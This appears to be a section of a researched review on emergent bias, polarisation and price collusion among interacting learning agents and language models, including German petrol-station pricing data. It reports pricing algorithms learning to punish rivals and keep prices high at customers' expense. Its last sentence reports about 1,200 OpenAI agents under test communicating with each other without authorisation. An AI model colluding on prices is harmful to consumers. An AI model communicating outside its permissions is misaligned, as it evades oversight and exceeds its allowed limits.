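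Opinions on political statements drifted to the right in three of the four models. El and colleagues suggest that communication may amplify biases inherited from the underlying language model. The count of changed majorities is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because communities that began on the left would have more room to move right. The choice of the 20 statements and the profiles could also affect the direction of the drift. The profiles and weights stayed fixed, so the change occurred within a session.

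### Discrimination and polarisation

El and colleagues decided which agents in their communities were friendly, whereas Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, let trust develop along with opinions. Each of their simulated agents is a simple learner with adjustable weights that turn a description of an issue into a yes or no. When an agent hears another's opinion, it updates both its weights and its trust in the speaker. It moves towards the views of speakers it trusts and away from those it distrusts, and agreement increases trust. If a trusted speaker says something surprising, the agent mainly changes whichever it is less sure of, its opinion or its trust.

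This is enough to polarise a population. Agents that happen to agree begin to trust each other, which makes them agree more, and the population usually splits into two hostile camps.

Caticha and colleagues then gave each agent an arbitrary label, A or B, that had nothing to do with the issues. A biased agent adds b to its perceived agreement with a speaker who has the same label and subtracts b for a speaker with the other label. Suppose b is 0.5 and an agent's actual agreement with a message is mild, at 0.3. The agent perceives agreement of 0.8 if the speaker shares its label, so its trust in the speaker rises. If the speaker has the other label, perceived agreement is −0.2 and trust falls, even though the two agents agree. The researchers chose this bias, whereas the sellers' biases in the theory of preference evolution survived because they raised profits.

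In populations of 100 agents, the outcome depended on both the strength of the bias and the share of agents that had it:

| Bias | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **Very weak or rare** | Two camps that have nothing to do with the labels |
| **Favours the agent's own group, and nearly all agents have it** | Trust and opinions both divide along the labels |
| **Favours the agent's own group, strong, but many agents lack it** | Trust divides along the labels, but opinions do not |
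| **Favours the other group, and common** | Agents distrust their own group, and no consistent camps form |

In smaller populations of 40, Caticha and colleagues checked that discrimination without a matching division of opinion persisted over time. With half the agents biased at b = 1, the correlation between label and opinion was 0.033, and it was still 0.034 after a run 2,000 times as long. When every agent had a weaker bias of b = 0.5, the correlation was about 0.6. Testing agents individually could reveal the strength of their bias but not which of these outcomes a population would reach.

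The simulated learners change their weights, unlike the language models in this section, so they would keep their new opinions after a conversation ended. Caticha and colleagues tested whether a language model updates in a similar way, but only within its context. The model's answers moved in the predicted direction in 94.7 per cent of 550 tests of opinion and 86.0 per cent of 712 tests of trust. Each test used one language model, with invented evidence or scripted partners. No one has tested whether populations of language models reach the same four outcomes, or whether any discrimination would survive once the agents lost their record of whom to trust.

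## Evidence from deployed systems

Many firms already use software to set prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study which found that more than a third of sellers of some 1,600 popular products on Amazon did so in 2015. Competition law usually targets only explicit agreements, but if such programs learn, rival sellers might end up with high prices without ever agreeing on them. Calvano and colleagues simulated a market to find out whether this could happen.

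### Learning to keep prices high

In their main simulation, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to supply. Every period, each seller picks one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. If the sellers charge p and q, the first one sells

e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − q)) + 1)

where the 1 represents customers who buy from neither. In the equilibrium of a single period, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. They would earn most together by charging about 1.93, which gives them 0.338 each. But if one stayed at 1.93, the other could earn 0.41 for a period by cutting its price to 1.66.

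Both sellers use Q-learning with a memory of one period. Each seller estimates the profit from each of its 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, which makes 3,375 estimates in all. The estimates include future profits, discounted by 5 per cent per period. Each seller starts by choosing prices at random, then gradually shifts to the price with the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is 0 per cent if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100 per cent if they earn the joint maximum. They ran 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings 1,000 times each. The average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. At a gain of 85 per cent, each seller earns 0.320, which is 44 per cent more than under competition.

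Once prices had settled, the researchers forced one learner to cut its price for a single period. The other learner then cut its price too, and in most cases both were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other learner dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and on average it lowered the discounted profits of the learner that made it by 3 to 4 per cent.

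Economists usually call high prices "collusion" only when rewards and punishments of this kind sustain them. The learners' other results mostly fit that description. Learners without memory cannot punish anyone, and their profit gains were small. The gain also fell to 16 per cent when profits lost 65 per cent of their value with each period of delay, because future punishment then matters little. The gain was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

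### High prices by mistake

The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices even among Q-learners that had no memory or maximized only current profit. The threat of punishment cannot explain those prices, so the learners must have failed to learn that undercutting would earn them more. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion*, calling such pricing spurious collusion and tracing it to how the learners explored.

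Asker's learners explored without choosing prices at random. Their initial profit estimates were far too high, so each price they tried earned less than estimated and they switched to another. This exploration stops once the estimates have fallen to realistic levels, and a learner may then never retry a lower price that has since become profitable.

Calvano and colleagues compared random exploration with exploration driven by inflated starting estimates, in a market where the products were identical, cost 1 to supply and sold at any price up to 2. Learners without a memory almost always settled at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when they explored randomly, and at much higher prices when they started with inflated estimates. Patient learners that had a memory and explored randomly earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts.

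Updating only one estimate at a time also contributes to the mistake. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza showing that memoryless Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma can keep alternating between cooperation and defection if they explore too little, because they update their estimate for defection more often than their estimate for cooperation. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning corrects this imbalance. Learners that update every estimate at once make the mistake less often, but they need enough information about the market to work out what other prices would have earned.

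Customers pay the same whether collusion is genuine or spurious, but spurious collusion may end sooner because a cleverer rival could undercut the colluder without provoking a price war. High prices can also persist because the algorithms stop learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives a lower bound, for any number of firms, on the probability that Q-learners lock in prices above the competitive level when they stop experimenting.

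### Learning time and the choice of algorithm

At mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' learners needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if each period lasts an hour. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first. But when the researchers paired trained learners with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. The learners then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so training in advance would shorten the process but not eliminate it.

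Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, objected that these sellers start colluding too late for it to matter. At a discount of 5 per cent per period, profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total that a seller is meant to maximise. Until then, the learners choose prices almost entirely at random. They still earn 0.280 per period on average, more than the competitive 0.223, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive level. If the available prices were centred on that level, choosing at random would earn 0.172.

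In a simplified market with two prices, den Boer and colleagues found that the share of runs ending in collusive strategies fell to zero as the discounting of future profits disappeared, even though less discounting gives later profits more weight. They also showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern of prices after a forced price cut as collusive ones, so the pattern alone does not prove that punishment sustains the high prices.

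To examine whether a firm would choose Q-learning, Den Boer and colleagues matched it against Exp3, a version of exponential weights that uses only the profit from the price charged. The table gives a firm's profit, discounted at 0.01 per cent per period, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses Q-learning** | 0.49 | 0.26 |
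| **Firm uses Exp3** | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The choice between these algorithms is itself a prisoner's dilemma, where choosing Exp3 corresponds to defecting. If firms copied whichever algorithm was more profitable, the replicator equation would predict that Exp3 displaces Q-learning. However, the comparison covers only two algorithms, and they earned about the same at the original discount of 5 per cent. When two firms both use Exp3, their profits are above zero because of the list of available prices, not because they collude.

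The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in 2026 concludes that competition authorities do not yet have reason to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or program them to collude. In the simulations, competitors adopt the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings, which the paper takes as a sign that they would need an explicit agreement. This argument is weaker if sellers buy their software from the same supplier, because they might then have similar algorithms without an agreement.

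Faster algorithms partly answer the objection about time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a method called soft actor-critic in the same kind of market. One neural network chooses a price from a continuous range and another estimates how profitable it will be, so each observation also teaches the algorithm about nearby prices. The algorithm maximises its average profit, which avoids the problem of discounting. Prices could settle at a collusive level within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one period per hour. In 36 per cent of the tests, learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, a cut typically raised profit, but only by hundredths of a per cent.

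Six years is still a long time for a firm to wait, and in Frick's market demand never changes and no firms enter or leave. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, a competitor that came and went at random reduced the profit gain to less than 60 per cent and made many price cuts profitable. It is also unclear how many firms use anything like these algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in actual pricing.

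### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known market evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in aspects of a station's pricing that the software was likely to affect. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software was introduced, which supports the method but does not confirm that any particular station adopted it.

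Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions at a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. Simply comparing adopters with other stations could give misleading results, because a station might adopt software when local competition is already changing. A brand-wide decision is less likely to be a response to conditions in one small market. The method assumes that headquarters did not change something else at the same time that also affected margins, such as the brand's general pricing policy.

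Adoption raised margins only at stations that had local competitors. In a working-paper version, Assad and colleagues put the increase at 9 per cent. In markets with two stations, they found no change in margins if one adopted and an increase of 28 per cent if both did. The published article likewise reports that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if every station adopted.

This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations predict demand. Better predictions should also have helped stations without competitors and stations that were alone in adopting the software. The results suggest that it weakened competition.

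They do not show that the algorithms learned to collude. Prices could have risen in several ways:

- The algorithms may have learned to punish price cuts, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.
- They may have failed to discover that undercutting would pay.
- They may have followed a fixed rule. If a station automatically matches any price cut within minutes, its rival gains little by cutting. *Learning to Charge More* cites theoretical work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which simple pricing rules raise prices without any coordination.
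- The software's supplier may have coordinated its customers' prices. In an article based on the study, Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss collusion of this kind, in which the adopters are the "spokes" around a common hub.

The timing does not settle the matter either. According to Frick, margins rose gradually over a couple of years. Stations changed their prices about once an hour on average, so two years would be about 17,500 periods. That is a fiftieth of the number Calvano and colleagues' learners needed, and about a third of the number Frick's faster learners needed. The stations' algorithms may have been more efficient or started with knowledge from past data. But Frick notes that people took about as long to learn to collude in an earlier study of petrol retailing. The delay could therefore reflect managers learning to use the software, without the software itself learning anything.

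Calvano and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 reply that field studies usually cannot identify the mechanism behind high prices. A researcher who sees only prices cannot force one station to cut its price while holding everything else constant. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and run an equivalent test in a simulation of its market. If the algorithm retaliated against a forced price cut, investigators could check whether it had learned to do so or somebody had programmed it to.

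### Language models that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) extends the question to language models, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) extends it to markets where different language models compete. The objection about learning time is weaker here, because a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about cartels and price wars and may not need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn that undercutting a rival can be costly.

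This makes it harder to tell whether the model has learned anything in the market. A high price in the first period must come from the model's training or its prompt, because the model has not yet seen how its rival behaves. To measure adaptation, researchers could give copies of the model the same prompt but different price histories, including one in which the rival undercuts. They could then keep the history the same and vary the prompt. The prompt may matter a great deal, since the wording of the task changed which strategies won in Willis and Zúñiga Bolívar's tournaments.

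If several sellers set prices with the same language model and its developer replaces it, they may all start pricing differently on the same day. A researcher with only monthly average prices might mistake this change for rapid learning.

### Public networks of agents

The same difficulty arises on public networks where AI agents interact, such as Moltbook. If the agents start to behave differently, they may have adapted to each other, their owners may have rewritten their prompts, or new models may have replaced the old ones.

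Suppose that 800 of a network's 1,000 agents run on model A and ask other agents for help in 10 per cent of their posts. The other 200 run on model B and do so in 40 per cent. If all the agents post equally often, 16 per cent of the network's posts ask for help. If owners then switch 400 of the model A agents to model B, the share rises to 28 per cent. The network appears to have become more cooperative even though agents on each model behave as before.

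If researchers know which model each agent uses, they can separate this effect from the rest. Let qᵢ be the share of agents on model i and zᵢ their average behaviour, and let q′ᵢ and z′ᵢ be the later values. Then

change in the average = Σᵢ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σᵢ q′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

In the example, the sum that contains the changes in shares is 12 percentage points and the other is zero. But if the developer updates a model without renaming it, the formula wrongly counts the update as a change in how agents on the same model behave.

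Even when agents run on the same model, a change in their behavior may come from people. An owner who sees that a certain kind of post is popular may tell an agent to write more posts like it. The agent then appears to have learned from the network, although its owner did. To rule this out, researchers would need records of the prompts, or a group of agents whose prompts and models stayed fixed.

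Even those agents might change together because of an outside event, such as a news story they all read. A stronger test would randomly assign different posts to similar agents and compare what they wrote afterwards. Without random assignment, if the network chose posts to match each agent's past behaviour, agents would seem to have learned from the posts what they already did.

Researchers could clear the agents' memories to check whether they had adapted only in context. When an unexpected behaviour is discovered, information about how agents acquired it is often missing. For example, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test communicated with each other without authorisation, and it is unclear from the reports how they acquired that behaviour.
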